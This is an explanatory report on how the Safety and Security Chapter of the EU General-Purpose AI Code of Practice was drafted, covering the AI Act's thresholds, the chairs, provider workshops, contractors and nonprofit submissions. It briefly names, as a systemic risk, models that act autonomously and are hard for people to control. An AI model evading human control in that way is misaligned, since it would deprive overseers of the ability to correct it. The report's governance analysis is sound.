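# How researchers, nonprofits and companies shaped the safety chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

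## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models and how the Code was written

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Its Safety and Security Chapter ("the Chapter") applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models and describes how they should look for, measure and limit the risk of large-scale harm.

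Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and nine of them drafted the Chapter. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that over 1,000 others commented, a mix of AI companies, small businesses, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations. Which of them shaped the Chapter is disputed. The experts wrote it, but companies had meetings with them that other participants could not attend, and many of the ideas were older than the Code.

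### Which models the rules cover

Much of the AI Act covers AI systems, the finished products that people use, and sets a company's duties according to what the product is for. The rules on general-purpose AI models apply to the underlying model, whatever anyone later builds on it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, repeats the legal definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large models behind chatbots are the obvious example. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, regardless of where they are based.

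Providers of some of these models have extra duties because the models pose "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples include a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and one that acts autonomously and is hard for people to control. Because the definition depends on the state of the art, a model in this group today could in principle drop out once better ones exist.

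"Most advanced" is hard to measure directly, so Article 51 uses a proxy, a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) over a model's whole training. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation. In March 2025 the Commission estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers normally know in advance because big training runs need so much planning. The model is then presumed to pose systemic risk unless the provider successfully contests this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its measured capabilities, its number of users or its access to tools, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Publishing a model as open source exempts the provider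 from some of the ordinary documentation duties, but not from any of the duties on systemic risk.

The nine chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Chapter ("the chairs") doubted that the threshold would remain suitable. Their closing statement appears with the final text in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They wrote that they had always assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider options including raising the threshold or giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The Chapter's demands are therefore best read as written for a handful of large, well-funded companies, and some may look excessive if many more providers come into scope.

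### What Article 55 requires and why there is a code

Article 55 contains the duties themselves. The wording in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, an online copy of the article, and the Commission's summary together give four. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
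- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks, but it does not specify which ones, how much risk is too much, or whether companies may do all the testing themselves. Article 56 leaves these questions to codes of practice, which the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate". The AI Office is the Commission unit that organised the drafting and now enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

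*Recital 116*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives the official reasons for using a code. Codes should reflect the state of the art, take account of diverse perspectives, help to establish a list of systemic risks by type, and focus on specific measures to assess and reduce those risks. Speed probably mattered as well. The Act also provides for harmonised standards, technical standards written by the European standards bodies, and the drafters described the Code as a possible bridge until those exist. A code is also easier to revise than a law.

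Recital 116 allows people outside government to be involved in writing the Code but gives them no right to be. Providers "could be invited to participate", and the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society organisations and other experts.

The Commission told the drafters that the Code should not define the Act's key terms, change the thresholds, or deal with enforcement, fines and liability. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. A company that disliked the drafts therefore could not count on avoiding rules if the drafting failed.

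### What signing does legally

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 of the AI Act and show by other adequate means that it complies. A provider that signs (a "signatory") gets a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty. The AI Office may also take adherence into account when it monitors a company, and may count the company's commitments in its favour when it sets a fine. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later for new models and two years later for older ones.

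The AI Office can accept that a signatory did everything it promised under the Code and still find a breach of the Act. In its questions and answers, the Commission described adherence as a means to demonstrate compliance "while not providing a presumption of conformity". Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows a harmonised standard does get this presumption, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. Under a clause in the Code's second draft, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the law firm Crowell & Moring read the final version the same way in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

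### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024. The European Commission invited AI companies, other businesses, civil society organisations, rightsholders and academics to apply by 25 August to take part, and held a public consultation at the same time. Eligible applicants joined the plenary, the full assembly of participants, which met online for the first time on 30 September. The meeting had nearly 1,000 attendees, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

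The plenary had four working groups, and participants could choose which to join. Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright. The Chapter came from the other three: Working Group 2 on assessing systemic risk, Working Group 3 on technical ways of reducing it, and Working Group 4 on governance, meaning how a company organises itself and answers to others. The AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied. Their official job was to synthesise what everyone else submitted.

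After each draft, plenary participants could send written comments through a survey, speak in working group meetings, put questions to the chairs and answer live polls. Providers could do all of this and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, about three weeks before the first draft.

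National governments and members of the European Parliament had separate meetings with the Code's chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists three meetings in two weeks. On 27 November the chairs and vice-chairs presented the first draft to a steering group of the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states. They met the full Board on 10 December and a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December.

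The process produced four texts:

| Text | Published | Safety part | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Measures and sub-measures | 354 written submissions (on the whole Code) |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 19 Commitments | Written comments until 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 16 Commitments | Written comments until 30 March 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 10 Commitments | Adequacy finding on 1 August 2025 |

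A Commitment is a general promise, and a Measure is a step that carries it out. The second draft also had Key Performance Indicators (KPIs) to track whether a company had taken the step. The final text has only Commitments and Measures.

The opening statement in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives 427 submissions to the opening consultation and 354 on the first draft. Both figures cover the whole Code, so an unknown share of the submissions was about copyright, not safety. About 1,000 stakeholders could comment, but at most around a third of them sent a submission on the first draft.

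The drafts were also unevenly spaced. The drafters had five weeks between the first and second drafts, which they admitted was too short to deal with everything. They then took nearly twelve weeks to produce the third. The final text came four months later, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The safety part went from 16 Commitments to 10 during those four months, but the drafters published no draft in between, so outsiders have the least information about this period.

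After publication, Article 56 as it then stood required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether the Code covered the duties in the Act. The Commission could also approve the Code by an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the finding that the Code was adequate to 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since rewritten the paragraph of Article 56 that set out this process. The Commission now makes the assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and the new paragraph does not mention approval by implementing act.

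### What signatories promise

In the final Chapter, signatories make ten Commitments:

1. adopt a Safety and Security Framework ("Framework"), a written policy for managing systemic risk;
2. identify the systemic risks of each model;
3. analyse each of those risks;
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable;
5. put safety mitigations in place;
6. put security mitigations in place;
7. report to the AI Office on each model in a Model Report;
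8. allocate responsibility for systemic risk inside the company;
9. track and report serious incidents;
10. keep further documentation and, in some cases, publish summaries.

Under Commitments 2 to 6, a company identifies and analyses a model's risks before release, then compares them with acceptance criteria that it has set out and justified in its Framework. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. Between these full rounds, it runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, for example after a certain amount of training compute. The company must have its Framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Because companies write their own criteria, how demanding those criteria are depends largely on how strictly the AI Office reads the justifications.

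### How to tell who shaped a provision

A thousand people could comment, so almost any change between two drafts will match something that somebody wanted. It is therefore weak evidence of influence that the final text resembles a nonprofit's letter or a company's complaint. A good case for influence needs four things.

There should be a documented request from before the change. A group's press release welcoming the final text and claiming credit for it does not count.

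The text should then change to match the request, the more specifically the better. A stronger draft after a group asked for "stronger safeguards" is little evidence of influence, but it is much better evidence if a particular number, exemption or phrase from the group's submission appears in the draft.

The drafters should have given reasons for their changes, and they sometimes did, in the opening statements to the drafts and in their closing statement. These explanations are useful even though the drafters had an interest in looking independent.

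Finally, the rival explanations should be weaker. One is the law. The chairs wrote of "challenging legal constraints", which whistleblowing can illustrate. They considered existing legal protections too limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel for AI. A group's request on such a matter may have failed because of the Act rather than lobbying. Another explanation is simplification. The second draft had a separate Commitment on whistleblowing protections, while the final text covers the subject in a Measure on healthy risk culture under Commitment 8. Someone counting only Commitments would record this as a deletion. The drafters also warned in December 2024 that where text had not changed, they might not have got to it yet, so an unchanged clause in the second draft is poor evidence that they had rejected anyone's request.

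This test is biased towards people who published their requests in writing. The Commission promised minutes of the provider workshops to plenary participants, not to the general public, so a request that a company made aloud in a workshop may have left little record that outsiders can check. A missing document is therefore weaker evidence against company influence than against the influence of a nonprofit that posted its submissions online.

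## The case that independent experts decided the text

The simplest account of the Chapter is that the nine chairs decided what went into it. They wrote every draft and chose which comments to act on. The European Commission has favoured this account. When it published the Code in July 2025, it announced that it had "received" a text developed by 13 independent experts. This wording also suits the Commission because it makes the experts responsible for clauses that companies or campaigners dislike.

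Evidence beyond a press release supports the chairs' account. The AI Office tried to pick people with no financial stake in the result, and the chairs published reasons for many of their changes. Some of those reasons show that they rejected requests from respondents.

### How the AI Office chose them

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) sets out the rules for choosing chairs. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer on the form for joining the plenary. The AI Office looked for expertise in a working group's subject and experience with similar work, such as moderating large discussions or synthesising many people's comments.

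It also required chairs to have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their impartiality, and candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interests when they applied. The AI Office said only that it might publish the declarations of those it appointed, so the rules did not guarantee that outsiders could check them.

A strict reading of "other interest" would exclude almost everyone who knew the field, and the chairs later emphasized financial interests. In the second draft, they wrote that the AI Office had selected them for their independence, including "absence of financial interests". The equivalent passage in the first draft mentions independence but not finances.

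The chairs and vice-chairs received no pay, so they did not depend on the AI Office for income. They had to be available every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods, and the work ended up running until July. Somebody else had to support them, which makes their employers relevant.

In August 2024, before the AI Office had appointed the chairs, an opinion piece in Euronews (2024) argued that model companies would dominate the drafting anyway because they had additional workshops. The credibility of the process therefore depended heavily on the chairs' independence.

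### Who they were

The Commission named the chairs on 30 September 2024. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces the announcement with a short biography of each chair. The details below come from those biographies, so they describe the chairs' positions when drafting began.

| Role | Name | Position | Other relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group 2, chair | Matthias Samwald | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | Research on AI for science and medicine, including its safety and reliability |
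| Working Group 2, vice-chair | Marta Ziosi | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Standards for advanced AI; earlier research on algorithmic bias; founder of the nonprofit AI for People |
| Working Group 2, vice-chair | Alexander Zacherl | Independent systems designer | Helped build two technical teams at the UK AI Safety Institute; earlier worked at DeepMind |
| Working Group 3, chair | Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute | Deep learning pioneer; joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award |
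| Working Group 3, vice-chair | Daniel Privitera | Founder and executive director, KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin | Lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| Working Group 3, vice-chair | Nitarshan Rajkumar | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge | Former adviser to the UK technology secretary; co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute; earlier a researcher at Mila |
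| Working Group 4, chair | Marietje Schaake | Fellow, Stanford University | Member of the European Parliament, 2009–2019; member of the UN's advisory body on AI |
| Working Group 4, vice-chair | Anka Reuel | PhD candidate, Stanford University | Research on technical AI governance; fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center |
| Working Group 4, vice-chair | Markus Anderljung | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | Former deputy director of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation; secondment to the UK Cabinet Office |

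Samwald's university, MedUni Vienna, gives the same position for him in *Matthias Samwald helps shape the world's first practice guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024). After the Chapter was published, the university credited him with a key role in drafting it (MedUni Vienna, 2025). But an employer's press release is weak evidence of who wrote what, and all 13 chairs and vice-chairs signed the drafts' opening statements. Outsiders can tell which working group handled a subject, but rarely who wrote a particular clause.

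On paper, the group looks independent of the companies it was writing rules for. None of the nine biographies lists a current job at a company that develops large models. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, but had since helped set up the UK government's body for testing advanced models. Rajkumar co-founded the same body.

The chairs look less independent of the AI safety field. Privitera ran an AI policy nonprofit, Anderljung had helped run a governance research organisation, and several of the others had worked on evaluating or governing advanced models. A rule about financial interests does not cover such prior commitments, and it probably shouldn't, because the AI Office needed people who understood the subject. But these commitments make it harder to claim that AI-safety nonprofits won a particular clause, because some of the chairs may have wanted the same clause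 before they received any submissions.

The second draft has an example of how the chairs' earlier work could enter the text. One of their considerations in choosing which systemic risks to list was whether major international documents recognised the risk. They named four:

- the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers;
- the interim International Scientific Report;
- the interim report of the UN advisory body;
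- an OECD paper on future AI risks.

Privitera was lead writer of the scientific report, Schaake sat on the UN body, and Anderljung belonged to an OECD expert group on AI futures. This was not improper, since the Act requires drafters to take account of international approaches, and specialists in a small field will often have worked on its main documents. But probably few of the roughly one thousand other participants had a comparable advantage.

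### What the chairs controlled

The chairs' official task was to synthesise other people's submissions, but the volume of comments and the lack of time gave them a lot of discretion. Comments on the first draft were due at noon on 28 November 2024, and the second draft came out on 19 December, so the chairs and vice-chairs had three weeks to go through 354 submissions and rewrite the Code. The AI Office counted more than 1,600 responses over three rounds of drafting, according to a closing message reposted by CEPIC, a picture industry association. Many of these responses must have conflicted, and the chairs had to choose between them.

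The chairs could also change the structure of the Code. The AI Office had asked for KPIs "as appropriate", and the chairs proposed more than 40 in the safety part of the second draft, including a target that 80% of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier should be state of the art. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released within three months, has none. The chairs wrote that they had strengthened the reporting Commitments instead, and that nobody should expect KPIs in the final version.

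Their control was limited from the start. The European AI Office oversaw the process, hired contractors to help run it and gave the chairs legal advice. Working Group 2 was to base its list of risks on a proposal from the AI Office. In the second draft, the chairs acknowledged that this list, one of the most important parts of the Chapter, might belong in AI Office guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that did not sign.

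The legal advice is especially hard to assess. If an official told the chairs that a clause went beyond the Act, the chairs had a strong reason to drop it, and the exchange may not have left a public record. The chairs could refuse a suggestion from the AI Office, but officials would also judge whether the finished text was adequate.

The chairs also needed companies to sign. The AI Office planned to let providers say at the closing plenary whether they expected to use the Code. A strict text that no company signed would have achieved little, so the chairs had a reason to consider what companies would tolerate even when no company had complained. Even if the chairs made the decisions themselves, as they claim, their financial independence from companies did not free them from considering company preferences.

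### How the chairs explained their changes

The safety part of the second draft has nearly 20 boxes headed "explanation of changes", in which the chairs summarised the feedback on the first draft and how they had responded to it. These boxes are the best evidence for the chairs' account, partly because the chairs wrote them at the time of the changes rather than after publication.

The chairs sometimes explained why they refused a change. Under the first draft, a company had to estimate how much computing power a training run would need and notify the AI Office if this put the model over the threshold. Some respondents objected that making an estimate was an extra obligation. The chairs kept the requirement, arguing that companies were unlikely to start such expensive runs without an estimate. But they let companies skip notifying the AI Office about models that the companies had strong reason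 to think they would never put on the EU market.

Respondents made general requests about safety mitigations and security, and the chairs decided the specifics. On mitigations, some respondents wanted more detail about what companies had to do. The chairs added a list of mitigations to consider but declined to make any of them compulsory, because they thought a fixed set might become outdated or even counterproductive. On security, respondents wanted something more concrete, so the chairs chose a specific level of protection from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation, and wrote that they expected feedback on it.

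Other boxes record concessions to companies. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required companies to send the AI Office their safety reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before release. Providers worried that this implied they needed approval. The second draft required the report by the time of release and made sending it two weeks earlier optional. Some people wanted stricter requirements for testing by outside experts, while others wanted such testing to be voluntary. The chairs specified when a company would need outside testing and allowed it to proceed without this testing if it could not find a qualified tester.

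Four of the boxes name providers as the source of a complaint, but none names civil society organisations, which are included, if at all, under "stakeholders" and "respondents". The chairs may have listened to companies more, or they may have found companies' views easier to identify because they met companies separately. Either way, company influence is easier to trace in the boxes than nonprofit influence.

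At least one box is also inaccurate. Providers had said that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs replied that they had eased the requirement by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft already allowed that in almost identical words. The chairs' concession was to let companies publish similar documents instead, such as the model cards that many already released. The boxes are a useful guide to what the chairs thought they were doing, but the drafts are better evidence of what changed.

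### Measure 13.8: a rule that the chairs dropped

The clearest example of the chairs changing their minds is Measure 13.8 of the first draft, titled "Equivalency". Under this one-sentence measure, companies would ensure that any safety report they shared with the AI Office "is the same as what is used internally" to decide whether to develop or release a model. Its likely purpose was to stop a company from writing a frank report for its managers and a more reassuring one for the regulator.

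Five weeks later, the European Commission published the second draft without the rule. In it, the chairs explained that some respondents had called the requirement onerous and bad for internal decision-making. They said it could backfire, for example if legal departments demanded strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. If companies also had to send the regulator everything their managers relied on, a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody wrote down anything alarming.

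The chairs instead asked companies to include in the Model Report the reasoning and information they used to justify releasing the model. Companies had to connect the evidence clearly to their safety claims and state when the report's conclusions would no longer hold.

A second edit went in the same direction. The first draft required the safety report to "form the basis" of decisions about the model. The second draft required it to document the results of the risk assessment and the justification for the decisions, so managers would use the report to explain their decisions to the AI Office rather than to make them.

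The chairs' reasoning is plausible, since a disclosure rule does little good if it discourages people from finding things out. But under the original rule, the AI Office could have compared the report it received with the one managers had used, and any difference would have been a breach. The replacement lets a company write two documents, and the AI Office has to judge from the one it receives whether the reasoning is complete.

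This example shows that outside comments could persuade the chairs to delete a rule they had written themselves, but it doesn't show who made those comments. Respondents requested a change, the text changed to match, and the chairs gave a reason. The chairs had not invited comments on this point in particular. The first draft has boxes of open questions under many of its Measures, but none under Measure 13. The chairs attributed the objection only to "some respondents". A concern about legal departments sounds like it came from a company, though a researcher who had worked at one could also have raised it.

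These boxes cover only the first revision, between November and December 2024. The chairs' closing statement is much less specific about the last four months of drafting, when the text took its final form. They wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but did not say which clauses they had traded away.

### What the chairs asked the Commission to do

In their closing statement of July 2025 (in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), the chairs called the Chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Most of the statement, though, was about what the Commission still had to do to make the Chapter work, which the chairs could not do themselves.

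The number of companies in scope was one such matter. In December 2024 the chairs warned that if more than a few providers were covered, they might have to change the draft significantly, for example by adding tiers that reserved the most demanding rules for the riskiest models. By March 2025 they thought information from the AI Office had confirmed their assumption that the number would be small. In July, when the text was finished and they could no longer adjust it themselves, they again pressed the Commission to keep the number down, and said they had repeatedly told the AI Office about their assumption. Besides changes to the threshold, they suggested that the Commission announce it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

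The whistleblowing provisions had a similar limit. The chairs could write commitments for companies, but they could not oblige the AI Office to provide the complaints channel those commitments relied on. In the first draft, companies promised to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, "provided such a mailbox is operational", and the second draft had a similar condition. In July 2025 the chairs were still asking for a dedicated channel where people could report anonymously, with the same rights as users of national reporting channels, including deadlines for a response and clear rules on trade secrets.

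They also asked for far more staff: 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall, figures another group of experts had recently proposed. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) as a model for recruiting, with higher pay, faster hiring and trips to California to approach candidates in person. Two of the chairs had helped to build that institute, so they knew its methods well but were hardly neutral judges of them. The request follows from how they wrote the Chapter, since the AI Office needs people who can tell a good justification of a company's risk criteria from a bad one.

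The chairs also asked for a foresight unit to follow developments in advanced AI. They had seen AI Office staff constantly working to urgent deadlines, and wrote that it was "nobody's job" to look at what was coming and work out what it meant for the office.

Finally, they wanted a regular way to update the Chapter. They had already made recommendations on this in an appendix to the third draft. In July they proposed a review about every two years, emergency updates in very rare cases, and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology changed.

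The AI Office was working on one piece of that guidance by mid-2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) invited experts to an online workshop, provisionally set for 15 July, on how independent and how well qualified outside evaluators should be under the Code. The chairs had anticipated such guidance 18 months earlier, in December 2024, when they wrote that the AI Office would provide a list of recognised evaluators.

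## The case that companies had better access than civil society

The best-known challenge to the chairs' account came from two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany. Their joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, released on 30 April 2025, argued that big technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting and used them to weaken the Code.

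The two groups interviewed insiders and read lobby papers from Meta, Google and Microsoft, some of them confidential. Some interviewees are anonymous, and most of the named ones worked for organisations that were competing with companies for the chairs' attention. The investigation is most reliable on how the meetings worked, because participants described rules they had experienced themselves and the Commission had already announced the separate workshops for providers. It is less reliable on results, because it came out ten weeks before the final text and its claim that companies weakened the Code can only apply to the earlier drafts.

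### Who could speak to the chairs

The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, by the groups' count. The list of organisations invited to the provider workshops reportedly included 15 US companies, nearly half of the total, which implies slightly more than 30 invitations. About 350 other organisations could not attend. The invited companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as several European developers such as Mistral AI.

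The Commission had promised participants minutes of these workshops, but sources told the groups that nobody had sent them. Any failure to send the minutes may have mattered more than the closed meetings. If a company told the chairs that a type of test was impossible or too expensive, a nonprofit with contrary evidence could not respond to a claim it did not know about.

Other participants mostly relied on the plenaries and working group meetings, which were online and crowded. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, a polling platform, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though sources said controversial questions sometimes got no proper answer. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said people could only react to speakers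 with emojis.

Participants could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes came before they had seen the document under discussion. It was also hard for them to coordinate. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies. On the day the investigation came out, the Council endorsed the criticism in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

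Companies and nonprofits had the same deadlines for written comments, but the deadlines were harder for nonprofits to meet. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning, and participants had 19 days to comment. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people following the whole process. A source at an AI governance nonprofit said that the largest companies each had bigger policy teams than all the civil society organisations combined. That is surely an exaggeration, but there was a gap in staffing.

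Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. Van der Geest said participants were told there that only minor changes would be possible, but the text changed a lot over the next four months.

A later, more serious allegation concerns the same four months. On 30 June 2025, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a small number of leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, where he had been the director responsible for fundamental rights. Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a nonprofit that took part in the drafting. They did not name the companies or explain how they knew. If they were right, these companies had a bigger advantage than the workshops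 gave them, because other participants got only an online presentation of the main changes on 3 July, a week before publication.

The Commission denied the April allegations. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops.

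### The consultants

The campaign groups also objected to the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process: Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian one; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to earlier reporting, Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act, but none of its clients provided general-purpose models.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found commercial ties between all three contractors and such providers:

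- Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. It won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office.
- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year and could comment on its research priorities.

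How much these ties matter depends on what the contractors did. Insiders said the contractors handled communications, managed participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments before these went into the drafting. Summarising is the task most likely to have affected the Chapter, because the chairs were short of time and a summary can leave things out. But the campaign groups did not produce an example of a slanted or incomplete summary. Wavestone would not say which tasks the contractors had performed, and the other two did not reply.

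Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, was more cautious than they were. He said the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that industry ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. He still thought the arrangement could be politically problematic, and wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked.

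On 4 June 2025, the groups went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Their complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera, which they said had a direct commercial interest in the rules. They cited the Commission's tender, which required that contractors "must not be subject to conflicting interests" that could harm their work, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They also complained that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

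They had a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman warned against giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned. This was probably the BlackRock case, which Keating describes in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not properly considered conflicts of interest when it hired the investment company for a study on banking regulation.

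There is no sign of a public decision on the 2025 complaint about the consultants. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three open inquiries related to AI, and none of them concerns the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One involves the Code, but it began in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained about exemptions from reporting energy use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. Even a decision against the Commission would show only that it chose its contractors badly, not that they changed the text.

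### Which nonprofits took part and what they wanted

The nonprofits involved had different priorities. Digital-rights groups such as Article 19 and the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT Europe) focus mainly on discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democracy. AI-safety nonprofits such as SaferAI, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute focus mainly on severe harm from advanced models, for example if people lose control of them.

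Two open letters show how far the groups cooperated. The first, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), went to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in late March. Its signatories wanted to require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights and the risk of models producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The third draft had made these assessments optional.

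The second letter, which appears in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), is dated 4 July, the day after the final changes were presented. Its signatories wanted companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, as earlier drafts had provided for.

| Organisation | Main concern | March letter on rights | July letter on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 19 | Digital rights | Signed | |
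| CDT Europe | Digital rights | Signed | |
| European Writers' Council | Authors' rights | Signed | Signed |
| Pour Demain | AI safety | Signed | Signed |
| The Future Society | AI safety | Signed | Signed |
| SaferAI | AI safety | | Signed |
| CeSIA, a French AI safety centre | AI safety | | Signed |

The July letter was a quick response that listed its first signatories, so a missing name means little. In March, Pour Demain and The Future Society supported a demand that came mainly from digital-rights groups, so the two camps were not simply competing for space in the Chapter. The Future of Life Institute and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, are on neither list.

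CDT Europe made the most detailed case for the digital-rights side in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025). It mainly demanded that risks to fundamental rights return to the compulsory list. It also argued that documents about systemic risk should be public by default. The second draft of the Code had encouraged companies to publish them with sensitive parts removed, but the third required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

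CDT approved of much of the rest. It welcomed stronger rules on testing by outside experts, though it also wanted those experts to be able to question a company's choice of risks. It liked a requirement that companies define an unacceptable level of risk and have a process for deciding not to release a model. But it objected that companies would not have to apply these safeguards to discrimination or privacy. A safety researcher could have accepted nearly all of this, since adding risks to the list would not by itself weaken the rules on biological weapons or loss of control.

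WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence and technology, made similar objections to the third draft. It thought the drafters had put ease of implementation ahead of protecting rights. It was especially concerned about people's ability to detect AI-generated content and check whether footage is authentic.

The July letter is a good example of how AI-safety nonprofits argued. The drafters had said that the AI Act gave no legal basis for requiring companies to publish the documents they wrote for the AI Office. The signatories replied that the Act requires measures to be proportionate to the risks, and that publication would be proportionate. They argued that it would take little extra work, because the documents would already exist, and would let outsiders find mistakes in a company's risk assessment and prepare defences against the remaining risk. As a fallback,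 they proposed that companies provide the documents on request. Six days later, the final text required companies to publish only summaries, and only in some cases.

Few of these documents evaluate the finished Chapter. CDT was judging the third draft, and the July letter responded to a presentation. Two other organisations assessed the final text, and both were fairly positive.

In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS called the final Code "more balanced" than the drafts and welcomed its broader approach to systemic risk. But it remained concerned that the drafters had put the private sector's interests ahead of civil society's requests, and it criticised the "closed-doors process" with industry. WITNESS was inconsistent about third-party checks, regretting the lack of a more robust requirement for third-party evaluation in one paragraph and praising the Code for requiring regular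 third-party audits in the next.

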